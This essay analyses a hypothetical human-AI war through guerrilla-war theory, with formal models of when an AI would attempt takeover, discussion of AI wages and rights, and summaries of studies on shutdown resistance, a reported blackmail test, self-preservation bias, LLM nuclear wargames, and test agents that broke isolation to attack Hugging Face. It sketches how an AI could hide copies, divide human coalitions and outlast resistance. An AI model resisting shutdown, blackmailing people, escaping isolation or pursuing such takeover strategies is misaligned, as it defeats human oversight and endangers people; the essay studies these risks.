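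The Murid War of 1830–59 is an example of a strong side removing its enemy's sanctuary. Russia was trying to conquer the Muslim peoples of the northern Caucasus, whose fighters raided its forts and settlements from mountain strongholds that only heavy artillery could break. To bring guns there, the Russians had to pass through the beech forests of Chechnya, where excellent marksmen attacked their columns and disappeared before the Russians could respond. In 1845 a large expedition captured the base of the resistance leader, Imam Shamil, then suffered thousands of casualties, many on the way out through the forest.

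The Russians eventually cleared enough of the forest to bring up their artillery and bombard the strongholds, and the resistance collapsed in 1859. Arreguín-Toft classes the Russian strategy as barbarism because it deliberately destroyed the defenders' environment. He also names the war as one of eight in which conciliation, such as amnesties or reforms, affected the outcome, so deforestation and bombardment were not the only causes of the Russian victory. The war also lasted 29 years, which makes it a poor example of his claim that strong sides win quickly when both sides use the same approach.

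In the South African War, Britain attacked the guerrillas' support instead. After British troops captured Bloemfontein, the capital of one of the two Boer republics, in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders met and were closely divided over whether to surrender. Fighting on as guerrillas would mean leaving their families behind. According to Arreguín-Toft, their faith that the British would behave decently tipped them towards doing so.

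The British burned the farms that fed the guerrillas and moved the people who lived there into camps. They divided the countryside with barbed wire and thousands of small forts, then swept it section by section. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, mostly of disease. Arreguín-Toft accepts that the British did not intend these deaths. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps. From late 1901, the army stopped bringing Boer families into the camps and left them on the ruined land, where the guerrillas had to feed and protect them.

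The camps caused a scandal in Britain, where the leader of the opposition, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, condemned the army's "methods of barbarism" in June 1901. But the scandal did not end the war before the Boers gave in in May 1902. Hunger and the condition of their families were major reasons for their surrender, and they had lost hope of foreign intervention. They also received acceptable terms, including money for rebuilding and a promise of eventual self-government. They had no less at stake than before. If anything, the harm to their families made it harder to go on, just as caring more about human life can make the losses from fighting for it harder to bear.

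The political scientist Alexander Downes argues that violence against civilians is more likely to defeat guerrillas when their population and territory are small and they have no foreign help, as in South Africa. Afghanistan in the 1980s was different in all three respects. Soviet forces drove millions of people from their homes, but many went to Pakistan, where the resistance recruited fighters and received foreign weapons. The Soviet army could not destroy this sanctuary without risking a wider war.

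Arreguín-Toft concludes that barbarism can win a war but always backfires on a state that wants lasting political control. He points to French torture in Algiers, which helped France win the battle there but also helped it lose Algeria. "Always" is too strong, since Russia ruled the Caucasus for generations after 1859 despite repeated revolts. Barbarism is more dangerous for a state that must answer to its own public or needs the conquered people to cooperate.

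A strong side can also take away the weak side's popular support without violence. Schu objects that the theory leaves out armies that try to win people over by protecting them and meeting some of their demands. Arreguín-Toft himself gives an example from the far north of South Vietnam, where small groups of American marines worked with local volunteers to guard one village at a time, then patrolled outwards until they reached the area guarded by the next group. He considers this effective but slow, which gave the guerrillas the advantage. The slowness would matter less to a strong side with no deadline.

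### What a capable AI could take away

If humans fought a capable AI as guerrillas, their popular support would probably be the first thing at risk, because the AI could attack it with information alone. It could pay informers, spread false reports or work out from phone records who was meeting whom, all without an army. Lyall and Wilson argue that modern armies lose to guerrillas because they know too little about the people around them. If that is right, an AI that could read most of those people's messages would lack the weakness that guerrillas have exploited.

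An AI's restraint might not last, because it would have a practical reason to spare people only while it depended on their work. Human attackers have also held back because of law, conscience and public opinion at home, but an AI might have none of these reasons. If people still counted on its restraint after machines had taken over their work, they would repeat the Boer commanders' mistake, with much worse consequences.

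Sanctuary would probably last longest, because the AI would need physical means to destroy it. People live almost everywhere, and a group in the mountains with no phones or radios would be hard to track through computer networks. Drones and satellites could make hiding harder, and the Murid War suggests that an attacker need not find every fighter if it can destroy what shelters them. An AI could cut off food supplies or release a disease that would spread to people the AI had not located. Fighters would also have no friendly state across the border if the AI could operate everywhere.

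New weapons could help human guerrillas as well. An essay published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences argues that cheap autonomous weapons let a weak side keep up harassment. The Houthis in Yemen, for instance, can hurt trade in the Red Sea without closing it, because a continuing risk of attack raises insurance prices and sends ships the long way round. Humans might similarly make an AI's supplies of fuel or chips unreliable, even if they couldn't stop them. But the essay also notes that losing drones does a government much less political harm than losing soldiers. Guerrillas have usually hoped to make a war unbearable by killing soldiers, but an AI could fight with machines instead.

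Early in a conflict, before the AI had machines of its own, it might be the one fighting as a guerrilla. Its sanctuary could be computers around the world where it hid copies of itself, and its supporting population would be the people who used those computers or worked for it, knowingly or not. Removing one copy at a time would be like chasing guerrillas through a forest. Shutting down whole networks would take away the AI's cover, but it could also stop hospitals, banks and food deliveries, so the AI could count on people to hold back.

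## What humanity and an AI would each have at stake

People would hesitate to shut down whole networks because hospitals, banks and food deliveries depend on them, but those services are also part of what people would be fighting to keep. At worst, an AI takeover would kill everyone. Otherwise people and their descendants would live on whatever terms the AI set, probably with no chance to change them later. In Mack's terms, this would be a total war for humans, with at least as much at stake as any nation has had in a war against another.

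An AI might have much less at stake. Suppose it has modest goals that a small share of the world's resources would satisfy, such as keeping a few data centres working on mathematical problems. Control of the whole world would give it far more than it could use. If people already let it do most of what it wants, it would gain little from attempting a takeover and might lose everything it has. The premise that humanity would care more about the outcome than the AI would is strongest in this case.

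But the case combines the most that humans could lose with the least that an AI could gain, and the two may not occur together. An AI that needed only a few data centres would have no use for most of the land, energy and metal that people depend on, so many people might live under its rule much as before. An AI that wanted all those resources would leave people with nothing, but it would also gain a great deal. The stakes would be most unequal if an AI with modest goals killed everyone just to make sure nobody ever interfered with it.

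### When a takeover would be worth attempting

Nobody has a scale for comparing how much people value their freedom with how much an AI values its mathematics. Predicting whether the AI would attack doesn't require one, because the AI would be choosing between its own options. Let G be how much it would gain from a successful takeover, compared with never trying, and L how much it would lose if the attempt failed. Let c be what the attempt would cost it either way, and p its own estimate of the chance of success. On average, an attempt then gains it

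p·G − (1 − p)·L − c

This is more than zero when

p > (L + c) ÷ (G + L)

The human stake does not appear in this formula. If people came to care ten times as much about keeping control, the threshold would not change. Their resolve would matter only if it lowered the AI's chance of success or made the attempt more burdensome for the AI. In the contest models, a side with limited resources may be unable to put in more effort even if it cares more.

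Three cases with invented numbers show how much the threshold can vary:

| Type of AI | G | L | c | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest goals | 10 | 100 | 1 | 92% |
| Ambitious goals | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 9% |
| Modest goals, but expects shutdown anyway | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10% |

The AI with modest goals and a lot to lose would have to be nearly certain of winning before challenging humans. The ambitious AI has just as much to lose, but it would accept a 90 per cent chance of failure because it would gain so much by winning. The AI that expects shutdown wants little, but it would accept almost the same odds because it has nothing to lose. Humans might care more than any of these AIs, but only the first AI would have a strong reason to hold back.

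How much an AI would gain depends mostly on how quickly extra resources lose their value to it. An ambitious AI might value the millionth data centre as much as the first. Even an AI with modest goals might want extra resources as insurance, such as spare power stations or machines to guard its computers. If this insurance raised its gain from 10 to 50, its threshold would fall from 92 to 67 per cent.

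Humans could raise an AI's potential loss by letting it have more of what it wants, but with an ambitious AI they would have to give up a great deal. The ambitious AI in the table already has something worth 100 to it and would have 1,100 after a takeover. To raise its threshold to 50 per cent, humans would have to let it have 549, about half of what it could get by taking over.

The losses an AI would take in making the attempt, c, matter most when it has little to gain. Raising c from 1 to 5 would lift the threshold from 10 to 50 per cent for the AI that expects shutdown, but only from 9.2 to 9.5 per cent for the ambitious one. Promising to make any takeover long and increase the AI's losses might therefore deter an AI with modest goals but have little effect on an ambitious one, which most needs deterring.

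The chance of success can also change while the threshold stays the same. An AI with modest goals and a threshold of 92 per cent is safe only while it thinks humans have at least an 8 per cent chance of defeating it. If it kept getting stronger, it might eventually be confident enough to try, without wanting any more than before.

### Shutdown as a threat to survival

The strong sides in Mack's theory had a limited stake because their survival was not threatened. But humans can switch off an AI, at least at first, so even an AI with modest goals might be fighting for its survival. In this respect it would be like the settler regimes that Mack left out of his theory.

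*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) traces the problem to the law, which treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them. A company whose AI shares only 40 per cent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 per cent, so it has a strong reason to switch off or reprogram the first. The AI has a strong reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. Even reprogramming would do this, because the altered system would pursue different goals. If the AI resisted, its owners and perhaps governments would try harder to shut it down, which would give it more reason to fight.

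Salib and Goldstein model conflict between humans and an AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. They also conclude that threatening an AI with further punishment would have little effect if it already expected its owners to switch it off.

The 10 per cent threshold in the table may be too high for an AI in this position, because a takeover would also save what shutdown would destroy. Suppose an AI has something worth 100 to it and would have 110 after a takeover. If it is certain to be left alone, it gains only 10 by winning and its threshold is 92 per cent. If it expects an even chance of shutdown, staying peaceful is worth only 50 and the threshold falls to 46 per cent. If shutdown is certain, the threshold is just under 1 per cent. People who made it clear that they would soon replace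 an AI could therefore lead a cautious system to attempt a takeover even with little chance of success.

An AI that only wanted to survive might not try to rule. It might instead hide a copy of itself on a distant computer or bargain for more time. These options could be safer than a takeover, but only if it expected people to stop looking for it or to keep the bargain.

### How patience changes the threshold

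Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would fight to avoid shutdown. In his model, an AI receives one unit of reward in every period that it runs. Humans switch it off for good with the same probability, s, in each period. It values a reward one period later at γ (gamma) times the same reward now, so an AI with γ close to 1 is very patient. At the start it can instead give up one period's reward and pay a one-off cost, C, to seize control, after which nobody can switch it off. The two options are worth

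staying peaceful: 1 ÷ (1 − γ·(1 − s))

seizing control: γ ÷ (1 − γ) − C

For an AI with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown in each period, peace is worth about 50 periods of reward and control is worth 99 before subtracting losses from the takeover. It would therefore seize control if those losses were less than about 49 periods of reward. An AI with γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk would accept losses of no more than 3.7 periods. One with γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk would not seize control even if it lost only the current period's reward, because it values later periods too little to give that reward up.

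Saklakov concludes that a capable AI with long-term goals will seize control by default unless it shares human values or strong outside controls restrain it. This depends heavily on his assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown, the AI with γ = 0.99 would be risking a peaceful future worth 50 for a chance at one worth 99. It would need about a 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. With γ = 0.999 and the same penalty for failure, it would need only 9 per cent. Patience therefore has much the same effect as ambition, because an AI that cares more about the distant future has more to gain by securing it.

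The model also gives the AI no reason to want control except its own safety, since its reward in each period is the same whether or not it rules. With γ = 0.99, if people never switched it off, peace would be worth 100 to the AI and control only 99, so it would have no reason to attack.

This creates a problem for Saklakov's further claim that peace is unstable whenever an AI would lose nothing by fighting. He argues that humans who knew this would shut the AI down first, and that an AI expecting to be shut down would have no reason to cooperate. But he calculates the AI's incentive to fight by treating the risk of shutdown as fixed, when humans decide how large that risk is. If they could convincingly promise to lower it, the incentive would shrink or disappear. Whether they could make that promise believable is a bargaining problem, and an ambitious AI would have other reasons to fight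 anyway.

### Whether every AI would want to survive

The usual argument for why an AI would care about shutdown is that almost any goal gives it a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once someone has switched it off. Saklakov relies on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which he takes to show that in many settings the best plan for almost any randomly chosen reward avoids shutdown. But developers don't choose rewards at random, since they are trying to produce systems that do what people ask, even if they don't always succeed.

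Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An AI may have several goals, and staying switched on may help with one while conflicting with another, such as respecting what people want. Even if survival would help an AI cure a disease, for example, it would not necessarily resist its doctors and engineers when they asked it to stop. To show that AIs would resist, the argument needs a further premise about which goals they will have and how strongly they will hold them. It needs an even stronger premise to show that they would resist when continuing would lead to a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the things an AI might want.

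Thorstad also discusses the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proof that, under six conditions, an AI that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button. One condition is that the AI cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when its owner asks. An AI could similarly prefer to keep running unless someone told it to stop.

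In the takeover formula, an AI like this would count resisting people as so bad that no gain could justify it. Saklakov represents an AI that shares human values in the same way, by making the disutility of seizing control practically infinite. Neither shows that developers know how to build such an AI. Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to assume that every AI would have a stake in its own survival, but whether a particular AI has one depends on what its training produced.

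### What tests of language models have found

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a test in which its model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad, who describes the test, accepts that it shows resistance to shutdown in some situations. We can't tell from one fictional scenario how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

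According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance. They gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

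Much of this resistance disappeared when the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown. The rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time after the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, but only 2 per cent of the time when they said that this instruction took priority over every other.

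Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. According to Thorstad, they told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they said they would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system. The second result is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive, because permanent deletion should have given the models more reason to resist.

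Thorstad adds that the maths test was one study of one task, that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. He is right that this is weak evidence about how an AI would behave when the consequences were catastrophic, but it is more worrying as evidence about obedience. Grok 4 often carried on after the researchers had clearly told it not to, and a model that keeps running to finish its work can be hard to stop even if it does not value its own survival.

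Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to detect a preference for survival without asking models about it, since training may have taught them to deny having one. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system, but replacing it when playing the new one.

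Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Newer models were not steadily better or worse: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reversed itself 20 per cent of the time and its successor, GPT-5.2, 61 per cent. When playing the old system, models often mentioned switching costs and risks that were not in the scenario, but they dismissed the same costs when playing the new one. The bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better, but it persisted when the old system was a known security risk.

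A simpler explanation than self-preservation is that a model might argue for whichever system the prompt assigned to it. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues asked for a neutral judgement of the same scenarios. Models playing the replacement mostly agreed with the neutral verdict, while those playing the old system often did not, so the researchers concluded that the bias came mainly from resisting replacement. But the replacement had the better average score by design, so a model arguing for it would often agree with a neutral judge anyway. The check therefore makes the simpler explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

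Wording also made a large difference. One version of Qwen3-30B reversed itself in 77 per cent of scenarios, but in only 32 per cent when instructed to accept replacement. The same instruction cut the rate from 33 to 3 per cent in a version trained to reason at length before answering. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one (the old one with further training) also reduced the bias. Telling the reasoning version that it was being tested lowered its rate to 20 per cent, which raises the possibility that models behave better when told about a test.

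Migliarini and colleagues think the remaining bias shows a robust objective that competes with instructions. This goes further than their own statement that the test measures choices rather than motives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) likewise says of a simpler test that a model's choice to continue rather than stop does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive. The paper also mentions research on models that act to preserve another model, which concern for their own survival would not directly explain.

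A low rate is not always reassuring either, because consistent answers can come from excessive deference as well as from good judgement. When Migliarini and colleagues asked models about real, named rivals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed at least half the time to be replaced by each rival, including some with worse published results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor 89 per cent of the time, but the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent.

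If these models have a stake in survival, it differs from people's stake in resisting an invasion, which would rarely depend on the wording of an instruction. A lasting preference should persist when the wording changes, but most of the resistance in these tests did not. This sensitivity also means that a badly written instruction could make an AI act as though its survival were at stake, and people might not notice until it resisted. The newest models in the maths and replacement tests date from 2025, and none of them had a realistic chance of taking over. The results are therefore some evidence of how models respond to the prospect of losing, but almost no evidence of how much an AI would think it could gain.

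### Giving an AI something to lose

If an AI did have a stake in its own survival, people could try to make peace more valuable to it, most obviously by giving it a legal right not to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would work, because people could not convincingly promise to respect the right as AIs became more capable. The right would also make AIs more secure only by taking an equal amount of control from humans.

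They propose instead that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. People might provide computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, for example, and both sides would be better off. A war would end all such trades, so each side would have a growing reason to avoid one. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy the other side, because the destroyed side could not sue, so peace would depend on the value of future trade.

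That value might disappear if AIs could do everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade could still be worthwhile, since an AI might do best to concentrate on its most valuable work and leave other tasks to humans. This is how trade works between people who can't take each other's property. An AI able to seize the computing power would have to compare trade with robbery, and once it controlled humans' resources, it might be able to produce most of what they could sell more cheaply itself.

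*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, proposes paying AIs wages. It first considers an AI that values every extra unit of resources equally and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. To keep this AI peaceful, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, leaving themselves with less than half. The AI would also find the offer hard to believe, and if it did receive so much, it might soon be able to take the rest.

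An AI that was risk-averse about resources would be much cheaper to satisfy. Such an AI values each extra dollar less than the last, so it would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Forethought suggests training AIs so that the value they place on w dollars is roughly

1 − e^(−0.01·w)

This rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, however many dollars the AI has. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that people have a 51 per cent chance of paying what they promise. If it gets nothing when either fails, it will prefer a promised payment of x dollars when

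0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01·x)) > 0.5

The smallest whole-dollar payment that satisfies this is $394, a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the AI thought people were 90 per cent likely to pay, $82 would be enough. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would need $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for the work of a very capable system.

The small sums work because they make an AI that could win an enormous prize behave like one with modest goals. Once it is certain of $394, it has 98 per cent of the value it could ever get from money. Taking over the universe would add only the other 2 per cent, so an attempt would need a 98 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if it used no resources.

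Forethought argues that this kind of training could work even if developers failed to give an AI the goals they intended. Risk aversion is a fairly simple trait, and developers can easily check whether an AI has chosen the right gamble. The AI could still have a useless goal, such as making paperclips, as long as it preferred a likely small payment to an unlikely takeover. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 if it was almost sure to succeed, rather than wait for a larger but less certain payment.

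The main doubt is whether an AI that learned caution on small gambles would stay cautious when it had a chance to control the world. Developers can train an AI on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes of $100,000, but they can't safely offer it a real opportunity to take over. Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically large hypothetical stakes. Hypothetical answers are weak evidence if the AI is deceiving its developers, because an ambitious AI that understood its training could pretend to be cautious until it saw a good opportunity to rebel.

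Some goals would also be dangerous when combined with risk aversion. In Forethought's example, an AI that cares only about human welfare and is strongly risk-averse might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future. Forethought therefore advises developers to combine risk aversion with goals such as following instructions and obeying the law.

People may find it harder to convince an AI that they will pay it than to find the money. They control almost everything an AI sees, and users and developers already have reasons to make it false offers. Forethought recommends paying AIs from the start, so that they see a long record of kept promises, and thinks this might persuade moderately powerful ones. It accepts that an extremely powerful AI could be so confident of winning that no payment would persuade it. If an AI with the value function above thought it had a 99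 per cent chance of taking over and a 98 per cent chance of being paid, it would reject even an offer of the whole universe.

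## Which side would tire first

Payment would not persuade an AI that was almost sure of winning, but the AI could lose that confidence if a conflict dragged on. France left Algeria and the United States left Vietnam because too few of their own people were still willing to bear the war. An AI could be worn down in the same way only if it had a home front of people or machines that might withdraw their support. Humans have one, so a long conflict could wear them down too.

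### Whether an AI has a home front

An AI might be a single agent with one set of goals. If so, it could still decide that winning was no longer worth the effort, but it would have no competing factions that could vote to end the war.

The single agent might even keep fighting after its losses exceeded the value of the prize, because it would have no reason to count what it had already lost. Suppose it values victory at 100, has a 2 per cent chance of winning each month and loses 1.5 a month by fighting. Another month of fighting brings an expected gain of 2 and a loss of 1.5, so it continues. After 100 months without success it has lost 150, more than the prize is worth, but the calculation for the next month is unchanged. People find it harder to ignore past losses. Some want to stop because too many have died, and others want to continue so that those deaths won't have been for nothing.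 To make the agent stop, humans would have to reduce its chance of winning or raise its monthly losses.

Many copies of one AI might also avoid the disagreements that divide a country at war. Citizens argue about a war partly because some of them die in it while others benefit. A copy that cared only about solving a mathematical problem would lose nothing by being deleted if the other copies could still solve it. But if training had taught each copy to want to keep itself running, they could disagree about which of them should take the risks. They might also come to disagree as they learned different things or received different instructions.

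In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. A large group of agents can evidently organise itself without permission, even for a minor goal. The 500 or so that stayed out may have objected, or they may just have been busy with something else. The attack also doesn't show whether the group would have held together if its members had needed to give up something they wanted in order to take part.

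An alliance of AIs with different goals would come closest to having a home front, because its members could question whether they were getting enough for what they paid into it. Goldstein describes how such an alliance might form. The AIs could begin with strikes against companies that use AI workers, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later make decisions by online vote. Eventually they might tax other AIs to pay for a police force, and use cyberattacks to punish those that refused.

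Goldstein thinks the AI side's structure matters less than its strategic situation, and he deliberately leaves out disputes between interest groups within each side. This simplification is reasonable when asking whether a war would start. But political attrition is a dispute of this kind, so the AI side's structure matters much more when asking who would give up.

Suppose three AIs value victory at 100, 40 and 10, and each suffers the same losses. If a takeover needs all three, the attempt ends when losses pass 10 and the least committed AI leaves. If any two are enough, it ends when losses pass 40. If each could win alone, it lasts until losses pass 100. Humans would therefore gain most by making a separate peace with an AI that the others need, such as the only one able to run a chip factory.

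In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four language models played 320 games in which they could go to war with one another. War broke out in 65 per cent of the basic games and 81 per cent of those with more players, but in only 42.5 per cent when the players could communicate. The players had no common enemy, so these results only hint at how an alliance against humans would behave. Real AIs would probably find ways to communicate, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. If their alliance did collapse into a war among themselves, people might suffer as much as they would have under attack.

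### What could wear an AI down

An AI would face the steady burden of keeping its computers running. If it used 100,000 chips that each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would come to $288,000 a day, or about $105 million a year. An AI in hiding would have to earn or steal this money, and its payments might help investigators find it.

But the AI could also shut down most of its copies and wait. A stored copy needs no electricity, whereas soldiers have to eat even when they aren't fighting. The AI would therefore lose almost nothing by waiting, which is a great advantage in a war of attrition.

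Fighting would also take up computers that an AI could have used for something else. An AI that wanted to do mathematics would have to delay some of it, although, unlike a government, it would have no ministries competing with an army for money. The less patient the AI, the more the delay would bother it. An AI that wanted a particular proof this year would tire of a long conflict sooner than one that wanted as many proofs as possible over the next million years.

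An early AI would need people to run the power stations and chip factories until machines could replace them. These workers would be the nearest thing it had to a home front. They could become frightened, exhausted or ashamed of their work, and their families could turn against them. The AI might therefore be easiest to wear down during this period.

Copies of the AI might desert as well. If each wanted to survive, people could offer a secure computer to any copy that gave itself up. A copy might know everything the AI knew when it made the copy, whereas an ordinary deserter knows about his own unit. Researchers could run a captured copy thousands of times to find out which offers and threats worked on it. The AI could protect itself by telling each copy very little, changing its plans whenever one disappeared, or training copies to prefer deletion to capture. These precautions would make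 it harder for the copies to work together, so the threat of desertion could slow the AI down even if no copy deserted.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of themselves, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

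At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, meaning an alert or anything more severe, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford and worked on a similar study in 2024, has noticed the same tendency. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she told Politico, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

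Humans could not outlast an AI that never gave in, but the rules of Payne's game gave the players little reason to concede. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Conceding would usually have made a losing player lose faster. The players could not end the game by agreeing on peace, and civilian deaths did not count against the winner. The prompts also described one leader as anxious not to look weak and the other as having staked his reputation on defying his rivals.

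The scoring has a similar effect in the war game that *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) used to compare 15 models. A win earns 3 points, an agreed peace 1, surrender to an ultimatum 0.5, and defeat or mutual destruction nothing. Two evenly matched players who expect one of them to win each expect 1.5 points from fighting, so both should refuse peace. Surrender earns more on average than fighting only when a player's chance of winning is below one in six. Only one of the 54 matches ended in an agreed peace. Players who simply wanted points would also have refused most offers, although the models may be stubborn as well.

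Deadlines made a large difference in Payne's games. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then, close to final defeat, ordered a large nuclear attack. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the particular crises they came with. However, in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, war broke out in all 80 games in which the players knew when the game would end. A player that is about to lose everything has little reason to avoid a gamble, and the same may be true of an AI that knows when people will switch it off.

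Some of the escalation in Payne's games came from simulated accidents, which replaced a model's nuclear-level action with one up to three steps more severe. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident escalated to all-out war. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals for each model include these accidents. Payne explains in his text how both of GPT-5.2's wars came about, but his summary still lists it as reaching all-out war in 14 per cent of its games. The study had not passed peer review when it appeared in February 2026, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

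Later tests with other designs produced very different rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. The models had no opponent and were not playing for points. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, but they recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

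Raising the stakes had little effect on most of these models. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Three of the eight models then became significantly more likely to recommend nuclear threats or strikes, by at most 8.3 percentage points. Repeating a question often changed the advice. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

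*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) describes a game with the opposite incentives. Nine models advised a country on the last move of a contest that its leaders expected to win. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the language and the situation, although the same model almost never recommended a nuclear strike in tests by Jensen and colleagues.

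Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, but its choices depended heavily on language. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in, it launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned the deaths a strike would cause, which the prompt had left out. The situation and the prize were the same each time, so the model's stakes cannot explain the difference.

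If these models have a stable tolerance for losses, none of the games has measured it. The same model can look like a pacifist or a fanatic depending on the scoring, the deadline and the language. The models also lost nothing real by persisting, and neither did the volunteers in Kertzer's experiments on resolve. A better test would make a model use up something it needed for another goal, such as computing time for a task it was trying to finish, and record when it gave up.

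### Whether people would each do their share

A shared interest in keeping control does not give each person a reason to make sacrifices for it. Suppose a million people could help resist an AI. Each values continued human control at $1 million and would lose $10,000 in income and other burdens by helping. If they all help, the chance of success rises by 50 percentage points, and each person adds a millionth of that. Each person's own help is therefore worth only 50 cents to them, so they do better to keep the $10,000 and leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. If everyone does this, nobody resists, even though each person would have given up $10,000 for a gain worth $500,000 if everyone had helped.

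Caring about each other gives people much more reason to help than caring more about the outcome does. If everyone valued human control ten times as much, helping would be worth only $5 to each person. If each person gave every other person's loss just 2 per cent of the weight of their own, helping would be worth about $10,000 to them, enough to cover the sacrifice.

Free-riding is also less tempting for people whose help matters a lot. An engineer who could raise the chance of success by one percentage point, perhaps by disabling a data centre, would break even at $10,000 without caring about anyone else. But an AI would try hardest to bribe or threaten these people.

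Governments exist partly to solve this problem. They can tax and conscript people who would rather not contribute. Guerrilla movements do something similar with discipline and social pressure, as North Vietnam did with its self-criticism sessions. But there is no world government to make countries contribute in the same way, so each might wait for the others to act.

An AI could also offer some countries a better deal than resisting. Suppose ten countries each value human control at 100. Each country that resists adds 6 percentage points to the chance of success and loses 10 by fighting. If all ten resist, the chance is 60 per cent and each can expect 60 minus 10, or 50. The AI promises one country 51, and that country accepts. The other nine now have a 54 per cent chance and can expect only 44 each, so the next country accepts 45. When two are left, one accepts 3, and the last then stops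 resisting without being offered anything. The AI has promised 243 in total, less than half the 510 needed to give all ten countries 51.

An AI could gain allies much as Cortés did, by promising a poor country factories, a separatist movement its own state, or a company a lead over its rivals. Each could tell itself that it was using the AI, as the Tlaxcalans may have thought they were using the Spaniards.

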